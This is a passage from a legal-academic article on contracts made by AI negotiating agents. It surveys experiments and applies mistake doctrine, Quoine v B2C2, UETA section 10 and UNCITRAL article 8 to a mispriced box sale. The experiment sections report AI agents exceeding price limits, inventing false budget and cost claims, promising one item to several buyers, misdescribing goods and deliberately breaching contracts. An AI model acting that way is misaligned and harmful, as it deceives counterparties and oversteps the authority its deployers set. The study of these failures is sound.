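Writing good standard terms for AI agents requires some idea of which disputes the agents will cause. The views on contract formation also rest on assumptions about how agents behave. Gervais and Nay's claim that deployers accept the risk of delegated discretion is easier to defend if deployers know roughly how large that risk is. The European Law Institute's article 22 and the optional article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law both rely on reasonable expectations, so they depend on how often agents agree to things their deployers would refuse, and on whether deployers could foresee this. Since 2025, researchers have let language models bargain with each other in thousands of simulated sales, and Anthropic has tried it with real goods.

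### Keeping to a limit

The simplest experiments give each agent a price limit. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 50 real products, from electronics to houses. The study gave the buyer's agent the retail price and a budget, and the seller's agent the retail price and the wholesale cost. It instructed both to refuse any deal outside their limits. Nine models, from the old GPT-3.5 to o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which were strong in early 2025, played both roles against each other and against themselves. Budgets ranged from 20% above retail to 20% below wholesale, where no deal could satisfy both limits.

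The small model Qwen2.5-7B bought above its budget in 11.76% of cases and sold below cost in 7.91%. For o3 the figures were 2.73% and 0.46%. GPT-4o-mini exceeded its budget least often, in 0.36% of cases. Buyers' agents overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, where the limit could block a deal. The purchasing manager's ceiling of $0.50 was well above the usual price of $0.40, so these results suggest the mail-order company had little reason to worry that the ceiling would be exceeded.

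Agents find it much harder to keep to a limit they have to work out themselves. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a buyer and a seller negotiated the quantity and total payment for goods with uncertain demand, and were told to reject any contract that would lose them money. The buyer's agent therefore had to calculate its expected earnings from reselling the goods. In 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, the weakest tier of models accepted a loss-making contract 19.2% of the time and the middle tier 0.6%. The flagship models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max) never did. When flagships from different companies negotiated with each other, three of 1,440 contracts lost money for one side, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

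GPT-4o-mini failed in 36.2% of these negotiations, although it had kept to its budget better than any other model in the consumer sales. Checking a price against a limit is evidently a different skill from judging whether a deal is profitable. So even if an agent has respected a price ceiling for months, its deployer has learned little about how it will judge an indemnity, whose cost depends on lawsuits that may never happen.

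A deployer also cannot count on mistakes being limited to small orders. People tend to bargain harder over cheap goods, where a concession of a few dollars is a larger share of the price. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) compared results across price levels for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models of that generation, and found no trend in how often any of them broke its limit.

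Some breaches come from the software around the model rather than from the model itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the company realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit in its access-control system. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new one. The company could have prevented this by making the agent ask for confirmation before committing, and the marketplace could have allowed a cooling-off period. Since the fault lies in how the company connected its own software, it is hard to see why the seller should bear the loss.

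### Anthropic's market with real goods

In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Each person's agent had $100 to spend. The employees exchanged the goods sold in one run, in which the agents closed 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listings.

Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. Two of the four runs, including the real one, used only Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Opus sold 44 items in one mixed run that Haiku sold in the other, and got $3.64 more per item on average. The same seller's broken folding bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and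 $38 when Haiku did. Across all 782 deals, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the $20.05 average price.

The participants did not notice, rating the deals Opus made at 4.05 and those Haiku made at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that chance could explain.

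Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale, but a more precise instruction can have a large effect. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* gave each agent a number for how much it would lose from a round of delay, and these numbers accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the agents split the gains. A deployer who sets such a number can better control and foresee the outcome than one who writes "negotiate hard".

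One agent in Anthropic's market bought its owner a snowboard identical to one the owner already had. The agent broke no instruction and stayed within its budget, so neither agency law nor the electronic-contract statutes would let the owner get out of the contract. An experiment that counts only broken limits would not record this purchase as a failure either, although most people would have refused it. Anthropic notes that its participants were volunteers and that the market was not especially competitive, so companies' agents may behave worse towards each other than these did.

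### Taking the first acceptable offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulation from Microsoft, tested whether agents choose well among sellers. In the larger version, 100 customers' agents looked for suppliers among 300 businesses, such as restaurants. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulation scored each purchase with this formula:

`utility = value × fit − price`

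The value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants, and the fit is 1 if the business meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. Suppose an order costs $20 on average, so its value is $40. If the customer asked for outdoor seating, buying the order for $18 from a restaurant that has it scores 22, while buying it for $12 from one that doesn't scores −12.

The commercial models did better than a rule that always bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. But according to Microsoft's summary of *Magentic Marketplace*, they came close to the best possible result only under ideal search conditions, and their performance fell sharply as the market grew. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer.

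If the mail-order company's agent had the same bias, it would accept the first quote below $0.50, and a supplier could win the order by answering faster. The company would still owe the price, because its agent would have shopped badly but stayed within its authority. The bias also gives a court less reason to infer from the box sale that an agent accepting $0.04 within seconds had recognized a bargain, since it might have accepted $0.45 just as quickly.

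### False claims and double promises

Gervais and Nay set up 100 negotiations over a software licence. They told one agent to minimise cost, keep flexibility and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the rounds allowed. The agents regularly invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions.

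Invented costs are worse for deployers than unexpected terms. A buyer who bluffs about how much it can pay usually faces no legal consequence, but a seller who invents a cost has made a false statement of fact, and the other side may be able to undo a contract that the statement induced. Gervais and Nay point out that principals generally answer for misrepresentations within an agent's authority. They give little evidence of how often agents invent costs, calling the tactic consistent without reporting a rate, and their account of the experiment does not identify the negotiating model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, built and ran the experiment and did the first evaluation with little human steering.

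*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) counted false claims and broken commitments in a simulated second-hand market with 100 agents. One model ran all the agents for 30 simulated days, then a model under test took over 20 of them for another week. The tested models were GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe the items' condition truthfully.

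On the platform simulated by Wang and colleagues, all five models still tried to promise the same item to several buyers, for a total of 71 attempts. The platform did not reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so each seller's agent had to keep track of what it had already sold. When the researchers added sales targets and deadlines, without asking any agent to break the rules, the attempts rose to 107. The agents completed 95 of these, up from 58.

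Instructions to exploit other traders affected GPT-5.4 much more than the newer GPT-5.5. The platform recorded some deals as complete although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had stated. The instructions raised the share of such deals from 13.9% to 55.5% for GPT-5.4 sellers, but only from 13.1% to 16.2% for GPT-5.5 sellers.

If an agent sells one tablet to two buyers, both may have valid contracts, and the seller must compensate the buyer who doesn't get it. The rules on contract formation don't help the deployer. A company that set its agent a sales deadline also couldn't convincingly claim to be surprised, because it chose the deadline and Wang and colleagues have published the likely effect of such deadlines.

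### Contracts that run for weeks

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had agents negotiate a contract and carry it out. In their simulator, ContractSim, a customer's agent and a caterer's agent agree on deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup over 11 weeks, with payments in between. Some versions have no unexpected events, while in others ingredient prices jump, suppliers deliver less than the caterer ordered and stock spoils, and only the caterer knows how likely these problems are. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

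The agents reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but no contract contained a clause for what should happen if a delivery fell short, such as letting the caterer offer a substitute dish or the customer deduct the shortfall from the next payment. When Sajja and colleagues prompted the agents to consider such clauses, the agents included them, but the contracts were little more likely to succeed. In 15.1% of cases, an agent accepted a contract that left its side worse off than no deal. In one of the two most unpredictable versions, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides.

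These models are newer than the flagship models that never accepted a loss-making supply contract when they bargained with their own copies. The difference is probably due to the task, because the supply-chain experiment gave the agents their profit formulas, whereas the catering agents had to work out how weeks of spoilage and missing ingredients would affect their profits. The deployer also has less to complain about when its agent omits a clause than when it breaks a limit, because the agent has not disobeyed an instruction. As in variant (c), a court would fill the gap with the ordinary rules on late or incomplete delivery.

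Sajja and colleagues then had the models carry out 180 prepared contracts against programs that followed fixed strategies. When the other side kept its promises, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and the role. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract most often when it was the customer, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. In one game, Claude Opus 5 as the caterer stopped delivering when the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. An AI-assisted review of the reasoning traces classified 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, although a trace may not show the real reasons for a decision.

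These numbers overstate what a business should expect. The simulation had no courts or reputations to lose, and the agents were told only to maximise utility, so breaching could only benefit them. Telling the agents not to break the contract first, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%, though the agents earned less. A deployer can therefore prevent many of these breaches by adding a sentence or two to the instructions, which makes it hard to argue that the breaches were beyond its control.

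### What a deployer could reasonably have expected

The evidence that losses are foreseeable is clearest for old and small models. A company that let GPT-4o-mini conclude supply contracts alone in late 2026 could hardly call a loss-making contract unexpected. For the strongest models, whether a loss is foreseeable depends on the task. They reliably stay within limits they can check, but do much worse when they have to forecast.

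Even a low failure rate produces many failures at scale. If 0.6% of the 12,000 weekend purchases were loss-making, the procuring company would have 72 bad contracts by Monday. It could have predicted that there would be some, but not which ones. The deployer would therefore almost always be held responsible if the legal test were whether it could have expected errors of this kind, but almost never if the test were whether it could have expected the particular error.

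A workable test would fall between the two and be based on the kind of error and its rough size. The packaging firm could have expected an occasional wrong quote. It has a better case that it could not have expected a quote at a tenth of its own price, but a failure rate alone would not prove this, because it does not measure how far past its limit an agent goes.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* deliberately left out the approval rules, cost databases and human sign-off that surround real procurement software, so its failure rates are for the models alone. It concludes that companies using weaker models need an automatic check on profit. The packaging firm could have had an ordinary program compare every outgoing quote with the price file and block any below the firm's minimum. This check is cheap and does not depend on the language model, so a court could fairly decide that a seller without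 one had taken the risk. An indemnity is harder to check this way because its cost is not listed in a file.

### Whether a gap between models can make a deal unfair

Zhu and colleagues measured what a weaker model costs its user. They compared 39 sales that every pairing of models had completed, with DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline. Against DeepSeek-R1, buyers who used GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers who used either earned 7% to 14% less. Some buyers' agents paid more than the list price, often after revealing their budget when the seller's agent asked, despite instructions to reveal it only if necessary.

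Courts seldom ask whether a price was good. American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable contract, but they usually look for both grossly one-sided terms and an unfair process, such as one side having no real choice. Selling a broken bicycle for $38 when a better negotiator would have got $65 falls far short of that standard. European rules on unfair consumer terms generally don't let courts review the price for fairness if the contract states it plainly. People have also always been free to hire a better negotiator than the other side.

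A party would also struggle to prove which side had the better model. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the more capable of two OpenAI models got the larger share of the gains whether it was buying or selling. That pattern did not hold between models from different companies. Qwen3-Max is a flagship model, yet as a seller it kept only 21.0% of the gains against Gemini 3 Pro and 33.6% against GPT-5.2. A general ranking of models would therefore prove little in court, and a party complaining of a mismatch would need tests of the particular models in the same roles.

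A claim based on the seller's conduct would be stronger than one based on the gap alone. A large merchant deals with thousands of shoppers' agents and could learn which models reveal their budgets when asked. If its agent then asked only those models for their budgets and raised its prices to match, the merchant would be exploiting a weakness it knew about. That resembles cases where courts step in because one party took advantage of someone who plainly could not understand the deal. Shoppers would rarely discover this, since Anthropic's participants could not tell good deals from bad ones even when they saw the results of all four runs. A consumer regulator with access to the merchant's records would be much more likely to discover it.

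### Measurements that would settle the dispute

None of the researchers asked deployers whether they would have refused the deal, which is the legally important question. Anthropic came closest by having participants rate their deals. A better study would randomly sample deals that companies' agents had made in ordinary business with the usual safeguards running. Researchers would ask the responsible manager about each deal before a dispute gave the manager a reason to disown it. The results would need to separate wrong prices from unwanted legal terms and missing clauses. None of the experiments tested whether a buying agent accepts an indemnity that its instructions never mentioned.

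Experiments on AI bargaining agents should also give the same tasks to human purchasing clerks, because the law of agency and mistake developed around people who also misread price lists and sign terms they have not read. If the clerks accepted as many unwanted indemnities as the AI agents, there would be little reason for a special rule for AI agents.

Foreseeability should be tested separately. Deployers and providers could write down how often they expect each kind of error before an agent starts work, and researchers could compare those predictions with the record. They would have to repeat this for each new model, since failure rates differ so much between generations. Accurate predictions would support the view that these errors are an ordinary business risk for the deployer to bear. If the predictions failed whenever the task changed slightly, the European Law Institute's exception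 for unexpected behaviour would have a much stronger basis.

Researchers could also show people in the packaging trade only the messages between two agents and ask whether they would have suspected a mistake. At $0.04 a box, most probably would. Repeating the test at $0.30 or $0.20 would show how large an error has to be before a reasonable buyer ought to notice it.

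## Whose knowledge counts when an agent makes a mistake

To get out of the sale at $0.04, the packaging firm would rely on the law of mistake, which depends heavily on what the buyer knew or what a reasonable buyer would have noticed. Nobody at the mail-order company saw the price before the invoice arrived, so a court has to decide whose knowledge counts as the buyer's.

### The rule between people

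In the English case *Hartog v Colin and Shields* (1939), a firm offered 30,000 Argentine hare skins at a price per pound when it meant a price per piece. A piece was worth about a third as much as a pound, so the buyer would have paid about a third of the intended price. The parties had earlier discussed prices per piece, as was usual in the trade. The court held that the buyer must have known the offer was a mistake, so accepting it did not form a contract.

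In *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005), the Singapore Court of Appeal applied this rule to online shopping. In January 2003, an employee working on a training template accidentally changed the price of a laser printer on a retailer's websites from S$3,854 to S$66. Before anyone at the retailer noticed, 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers and received automatic confirmations. The six buyers who sued had ordered 1,606 of them, according to *Unilateral Mistake at Common Law and in Equity* (2005). They would have paid about S$106,000 for printers worth some S$6.2 million.

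The court found that the buyers all knew the price was wrong, although they denied it, and that there were no contracts. One buyer had asked a friend in an online chat how the deal could be so good, and the friend replied that someone had probably posted the wrong price. This buyer ordered 100 printers and e-mailed 54 friends and business associates, saying the price might be an error but there was no harm in trying. Others had looked up the normal price before ordering.

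The court held that only actual knowledge makes such a contract void, meaning it never existed. A judge may infer actual knowledge from what a reasonable person would have realised, and wilful blindness counts as knowledge. If the buyer merely ought to have known (constructive knowledge), the contract exists, but a court may set it aside if the buyer also behaved unconscionably. This power comes from equity, a more flexible body of rules that developed alongside the common law. The distinction affects outsiders, because nobody can acquire rights under a void contract, but a court applying equity can protect someone who has since bought the goods in good faith.

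The sixth buyer's position was the most like that of a company with an AI agent. His brother, another of the buyers, woke him at about three in the morning to tell him of a chance to make money. He asked his brother to order some printers for him, without saying how many, and his brother ordered 330. The court treated the brother's knowledge as his. If the purchasing manager had sent a human buyer who recognised the $0.04 as a mistake, the same reasoning would defeat the mail-order company's claim. In both cases, though, the order is placed by a person, who can know that the price is a mistake.

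American law is more generous to the party who made the mistake. Under the test that Stern and Greenwood set out, that party can avoid the contract if the other side had reason to know of the error or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. A $3,600 loss is unlikely to make enforcement unconscionable for a company, but the same mistake on an order for ten million boxes would cost the packaging firm $3.6 million and might ruin it.

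The firm must also show that it did not bear the risk of the mistake. Under the *Restatement*, a party bears that risk if the contract says so, if the party knew its information was limited and went ahead anyway, or if a court finds it reasonable to assign it the risk. On that last ground, a firm without an automatic check on its agent's quotes may well bear the risk.

### An exchange that lost its prices

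In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to apply the rules on mistake to sales that no person had seen. Quoine ran an exchange where customers traded cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin and Ether with each other. It was also the exchange's main market-maker, continually placing buy and sell orders so that others always had someone to trade with. A program called the Quoter placed these orders, using prices from other exchanges.

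On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems but forgot to update the Quoter to match. The Quoter lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Nobody received a warning because the setting for such warnings was off. Over the next six days, other customers' trades used up the remaining orders.

Two customers had borrowed Ether from Quoine to trade with. The exchange's software kept checking whether they could repay, based on what it would cost to buy the Ether back at the prices on offer. On 19 April there were hardly any sellers left, so the estimated cost rose sharply. The software calculated that the customers' collateral was too small and bought Ether for them at the best price available.

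By then the best price came from another market-maker, B2C2. Its program normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of it, had foreseen that there might be too few orders and had added a fallback price to keep the program running. He first set the fallback at a very high number, then lowered it to 50 Bitcoin for one Ether and finally to 10. The market rate was about 0.04 Bitcoin.

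Thirteen trades went through at 10 Bitcoin per Ether or slightly less, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 Bitcoin for 309 Ether, which would normally have fetched about 12 Bitcoin. The exchange's software did not check whether the customers could pay, and one of them had only about 13.5 Bitcoin.

Boonen saw the trades the next morning and e-mailed Quoine at 6.15 with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine reversed the trades that day. B2C2 sued, relying on a clause in Quoine's terms that made a filled order irreversible. Quoine had also posted a notice that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but it had not told customers that this changed their agreement, so the court disregarded the notice. Quoine's main defence was therefore mistake: its customers had believed they were buying at roughly the market price, and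 B2C2 knew or should have known this.

### Why the majority upheld the trades

Four of the five judges found for B2C2 on the contract claim. They readily found that contracts existed, although neither side had known beforehand that a trade would take place or at what price. Both sides had chosen to trade through programs and to accept the results.

B2C2's program was deterministic and could do only what Boonen had programmed it to do, so the majority considered what Boonen knew. Under their test, a court considers whether the programmer knew, or ought to have known, that nobody would accept the program's offer except by mistake, and whether the programmer meant to profit from such a mistake.

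The relevant period for assessing knowledge runs from the programming to the formation of the contract. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* notes that the trial judge had considered only the time when the programmer wrote the software. The longer period covers a trader who learns of a fault after the software is written and leaves the program running to profit from it.

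The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected to the trial judge's approach. They argued that if knowledge had to exist at the moment of contract, anyone trading by algorithm would be immune from the law of mistake, because such traders do not know that they are making a contract. But they also argued that it was unrealistic to attribute knowledge of a future mistake to a programmer who had written the code earlier. The Singapore Court of Appeal replied that the programmer need only have foreseen the type of mistake, not its details.

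The trial judge accepted that Boonen added the fallback price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen knew the exchange might run out of orders, but he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at the fallback price and had not considered in any detail how that might happen. The majority gave no weight to his e-mail because it showed what he thought after the trades. If anything, they added, his surprise suggested that he had not designed the program to exploit such an error.

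Quoine's defence also failed at an earlier step, because at common law the mistake must concern a term of the contract, not just the surrounding circumstances. In *Smith v Hughes*, a racehorse trainer bought oats and found that they were new rather than old. The trainer could escape the contract only if the seller knew that the trainer thought the contract itself promised old oats. It was not enough for the seller to know that the trainer believed the oats were old.

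The majority held that Quoine's customers were mistaken only about the circumstances, because they had assumed that the exchange would not break down. The exchange had placed orders for them to buy at the best available price, and they got that price. B2C2's program had also quoted the price it was supposed to quote.

This part of the ruling helps the packaging firm, because its agent quoted $0.04, a price that nobody had entered, when the price file listed $0.40. The majority distinguished the two situations when they read Quoine's notice about aberrant values as covering prices that the exchange's system had generated and the customer had not intended. They remarked of such a trade that "this was simply never an intended transaction". The error in the box sale is a mistake about the price itself, as in the hare-skin case. The mail-order company could reply that a language model that occasionally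 writes a wrong figure is also working as its makers expect. But no person chose the $0.04 price, whereas Boonen had chosen the figure of 10.

### Lord Mance's dissent

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, agreed that this was not a mistake about a term and that the common law therefore gave Quoine no defence. But he would have set the trades aside in equity. Under his approach, a court would ask what any reasonable trader on that exchange would have thought, knowing what had happened. Such a trader could only have concluded that there had been a serious breakdown, as Boonen himself had said as soon as he saw the trades.

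Lord Mance's main objection was that the majority's test leaves out the facts that matter most in an ordinary case of mistake. When a person quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, the other side recognises the slip because it knows the market at the time. Boonen wrote his program many months before the trades. To satisfy the majority's test, Quoine would have had to show either that Boonen foresaw those particular trades or that a trade at his fallback price could only be a mistake. Lord Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not accept every result unconditionally.

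The majority considered this approach artificial. The parties had chosen a way of trading in which nobody would see the terms before the deal closed, and they had not bargained for a right to review it. A court that examined the deal as though a person had been there would give them that right.

Lord Mance answered that the law protects people against mistake, misrepresentation and duress even though they rarely bargain for that protection. He asked whether the parties had accepted the risk of such a breakdown. If a mouse ate the cable between the exchange and the Quoter, he said, nobody would be at fault, yet the majority's reasoning would produce the same windfall.

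Lord Mance's approach has limits. He preferred equity to the common law partly because a court can then refuse to undo a trade that would harm an innocent later buyer, and B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the Bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. He also left open what should happen if the party who gained did not recognise the error but should have. Fountain Court, the chambers of one of B2C2's barristers, describes the dissent as requiring that the parties actually knew of the mistake once the deal came to their attention.

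The mail-order company could avoid a strict version of the dissent if its manager looked at the invoice and sincerely thought $400 was a clearance price. The company would find it hard to convince a court of that at a tenth of the usual price, but easy at $0.30 a box.

### Why the programmer's knowledge does not work for a language model

The box sale has no equivalent of Boonen. The provider's engineers trained the model on vast amounts of text and never thought about the price of boxes. The company that wrote the surrounding software may have told the agent to compare suppliers and stay polite. The purchasing manager wrote only the size, the quantity and the ceiling of $0.50. If a court applied the majority's test literally, it would look for a programmer who foresaw that an offer at $0.04 must be an error, and it would find nobody. Every deployer would then have the immunity that Low and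 Mik warned about.

The majority did not commit to that result, since they confined their reasoning to deterministic programs. The trial judge had already said that the law would have to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". But a court should not put too much weight on the word "deterministic". The majority looked to the programmer because the program could do only what he had told it to do, and that reason does not apply to a language model, even if engineers make its output repeatable.

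The deployer's knowledge is a better candidate. The Singapore Court of Appeal referred to the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer's, so its approach could already include the purchasing manager. For an ordinary instruction the answer would be the same, because a manager who sets a maximum price but no minimum is not thinking about sellers' mistakes. But the manager's knowledge would matter in two situations.

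If a manager sees the first invoice, realises that the seller's agent has misquoted, and sends the buying agent back for another 10,000 boxes, the first sale might stand. The second would not, because the manager knew about the error before that contract was made.

In the other case, the manager tells the agent to look for packaging at less than a fifth of the usual price. The agent would find genuine clearance sales as well as errors. The company would be safe under the majority's main test, since not every such offer is a mistake. But the majority also put the point more broadly, saying it was enough if the programmer contemplated that a mistake might arise and designed the algorithm to exploit it. The broader version is better, because otherwise a company could freely hunt for errors as long as its agent also found some real bargains.

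### When the model itself flags the price

Unlike Boonen's program, a language model can comment on its own prices. The buyer's agent might write in its working notes, "This is a tenth of the usual price and probably a typo. Accept before they correct it." The same note from a human buyer would be as damaging as the printer buyers' chat messages.

Whether the note counts against the mail-order company depends partly on whether a court applies agency law or the tool theory. If the program is an agent, a court could treat its knowledge as the company's, as the Singapore Court of Appeal did with the sleeping brother. If it is a tool, the note is just an unread record in the company's files. Delaware's draft bill would avoid the problem for its new type of company by presuming that the company knows whatever its agent has stored. In other cases, a court applying the tool theory could still find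 wilful blindness if the company had arranged for such warnings to go unread.

The note would at least be evidence of what a reader of the messages could have noticed, but it would not be conclusive, since a reasoning trace may not show what drove the model's answer. The absence of a note would prove little, because many agents accept offers without writing an explanation. The packaging firm might ask an expert to give the same model the same messages and ask whether the price looks wrong. A "yes" would show that the model can recognise such an error when prompted, but not that it did so during the sale.

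A rule that depended on the model's notes would also give companies a reason to keep fewer records, because a company would lose the bargain if its agent wrote down a suspicion but could keep it by turning the notes off. Fewer records would make every other dispute about the deal harder to resolve. A court should therefore treat a note recording suspicion as supporting evidence but should not require one.

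The remaining option is the reasonable trader test, under which a judge reads the messages the buyer's agent received, considers the market at the time, and decides whether a competent buyer would have recognised a mistake. The programmer's history and the model's inner workings do not matter. The result is the same as if the purchasing manager had handled the order, so a company cannot gain an advantage over its suppliers by automating its purchases.

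This leaves buyers with some uncertainty. A shop's agent might offer a deep discount on purpose, and the shop could later claim the price was an obvious mistake after a buyer had relied on it. Human buyers already face this risk, but it would be worse for buyers whose agents make thousands of purchases a day, since they cannot review each low price before reselling the goods.

### Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

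Section 10 of the U.S. Uniform Electronic Transactions Act covers errors, but it does little for two companies whose agents deal with each other. It applies when a change or error occurs in a record sent between the parties. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives an example of each. A change occurs if a buyer orders 100 widgets and its computer system turns the figure into 1,000 on the way, while an error occurs if the buyer types 1,000 but means 100.

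Paragraph (1) applies if the parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors. If one side follows the procedure and the other does not, and following it would have revealed the error, the side that followed it may undo the effect of the mistaken record. Suppose the two companies had agreed that the seller's agent must attach the current price list to every quote and the buyer's agent must compare the quote with the list. If the seller's agent attached the list and the buyer's agent skipped the comparison, the packaging firm could get out of the sale. In the actual box sale, the companies had agreed on no such procedure.

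Paragraph (2) contains the special right. An individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent may undo it if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. On learning of it, the individual must:

- promptly tell the other side about the error and that they did not intend to be bound;
- take reasonable steps to return what they received, or destroy it if the other side asks;
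- not have used it or benefited from it.

A person who typed 2,000 boxes instead of 20 into a seller's chat window could use this right if the seller's agent never asked for confirmation. If the agent had first repeated the order and waited for a "yes", the right would not apply. It also would not apply if the person's own AI agent had made the mistake, because the right covers only errors the individual makes. The drafters' comment calls a mistake by an electronic agent a "system error" and leaves it to paragraph (1) or the general law.

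Paragraph (3) leaves everything else, such as the $0.04 quote, to the parties' contract and to other law, including the law of mistake. Paragraph (4) bars the parties from excluding paragraphs (2) and (3), but they can presumably still decide in their contract who bears the risk of an error, since paragraph (3) gives effect to the contract.

The drafters limited the special right to people because someone dealing with a machine may be unable to correct an error before the other side ships the goods. A company whose agent closes a sale in seconds has the same difficulty. But the drafters also wanted the party using the machine to build in safeguards. If the packaging firm could always undo its agent's mistakes, it would have less reason to check each quote against the price file.

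### Article 8 of the Model Law

Article 8 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting fits the box sale much better, but it is optional even for countries that adopt the rest of the Model Law. Some of those preparing the text thought a separate rule was unnecessary and might harm domestic contract law, while others thought it could help some countries. The article is aimed mainly at non-deterministic AI systems, though it also covers deterministic programs, programming errors and interference by outsiders.

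The article applies "unless otherwise agreed by the parties," so two regular trading partners can replace its rule with their own. It also applies only after the law has attributed the action to a party, so the packaging firm must first accept that the $0.04 quote counts as its own.

The firm must satisfy the condition that it "could not reasonably have expected the action." The court judges this objectively, as of the time of the quote, and may consider the type of transaction, trade practice and what the firm knew about its system. In the preparatory discussions, an action was unexpected if the party, had it known, would not have made the contract or would have made it only on fundamentally different terms. The firm would certainly have refused to sell at $0.04, but it is harder to decide whether it should have expected an error of this size.

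**"Knew or could reasonably be expected to have known."** This requires that the mail-order company knew or should have known that the firm did not expect the quote. If it did not actually know, the court considers what a reasonable person "in the same situation" would have known, according to the guide.

Those last words are the article's main weakness. If the company's situation is that none of its staff saw the messages, a reasonable person in that situation would have known nothing. The rule would then hardly ever apply between two AI agents, although UNCITRAL wrote it with automated contracting in mind. If the situation includes the messages its agent received, the test is close to Lord Mance's. The second reading makes more sense of the article, but the guide does not specify which applies.

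If both conditions are met, the mail-order company is "not entitled to rely on" the quote, so it has no sale at $0.04. It does not automatically get a sale at $0.40 either. The guide adds that the article can remove a single term. In variant (b), the mail-order company could try to use the article against the indemnity, arguing that it did not expect its agent to accept the clause. It would have to show that the packaging firm ought to have known this, which would be easy if the mail-order company had published a limit on its agent's powers and difficult if such clauses were usual in the trade.

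Paragraph 2 preserves other law and any agreement between the parties, so the firm could also plead mistake. The article does not assign the burden of proof. Under ordinary rules, the firm would probably have to prove both conditions because it is trying to escape the sale.

### The $0.04 boxes under each test

The table covers the case where the purchasing manager gave an ordinary instruction, nobody at the mail-order company saw the price before the deal closed, and the packaging firm noticed the error before shipping the boxes.

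| Test | Whose knowledge a court considers | Result for the $0.04 sale |
|---|---|---|
| Common law rule between people | The manager's actual knowledge at the time of contract | The sale stands |
| *Quoine* majority | The programmer's, or that of the person running the program, up to the contract | The sale stands, unless someone set the agent to exploit errors |
| The model's own output | Whatever the agent wrote about the price | The sale fails if the agent flagged the error and the court treats its notes as the company's knowledge |
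| Lord Mance's dissent | A reasonable trader who knew the facts, with the company's reaction to the invoice as evidence | The firm can probably undo the sale |
| American law of mistake | Anything that gave the company reason to know | The firm can undo the sale if a court counts the messages its agent received and does not put the risk on the firm |
| Section 10 of the Uniform Act | Nobody's, as the special right covers only individuals' own errors | No special right, so the American law of mistake decides |
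| Article 8 of the Model Law | A reasonable person in the company's situation | The buyer cannot rely on the quote if that situation includes the agent's messages and the firm could not have expected such an error |

The results depend more on what the court assumes the mail-order company saw than on how strictly the court defines knowledge. Even the generous American standard of "reason to know" does not help the packaging firm if the court considers only the information that reached the manager.

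### What would settle the point

An appeal court could settle the question in one case if it could not decide that case without answering it. The seller's agent would have to run on a language model and quote a price that no person had entered. The buyer's agent would have to accept before anyone on the buying side knew of the error, and the buyer would have to insist on the price after learning of it. The court would then have to decide whether to look for a programmer, as in *Quoine*, or to treat the buyer as having read its agent's messages. If a manager had seen the price in time, or the agent had written that it was a typo, the court could decide the case without answering the question.

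A country adopting article 8 could add a sentence saying that a party ought to know whatever a reasonable person in its trade would have understood from the messages its automated system received. American states could add the same rule to section 10, along with the conditions that already apply to individuals, so that the packaging firm would have to give prompt notice and could not keep any benefit from the sale. The firm should also have to pay costs that the buyer ran up because of the price, such as the $200 the buyer might lose by cancelling another order. Firms would then still have a reason to check their quotes.

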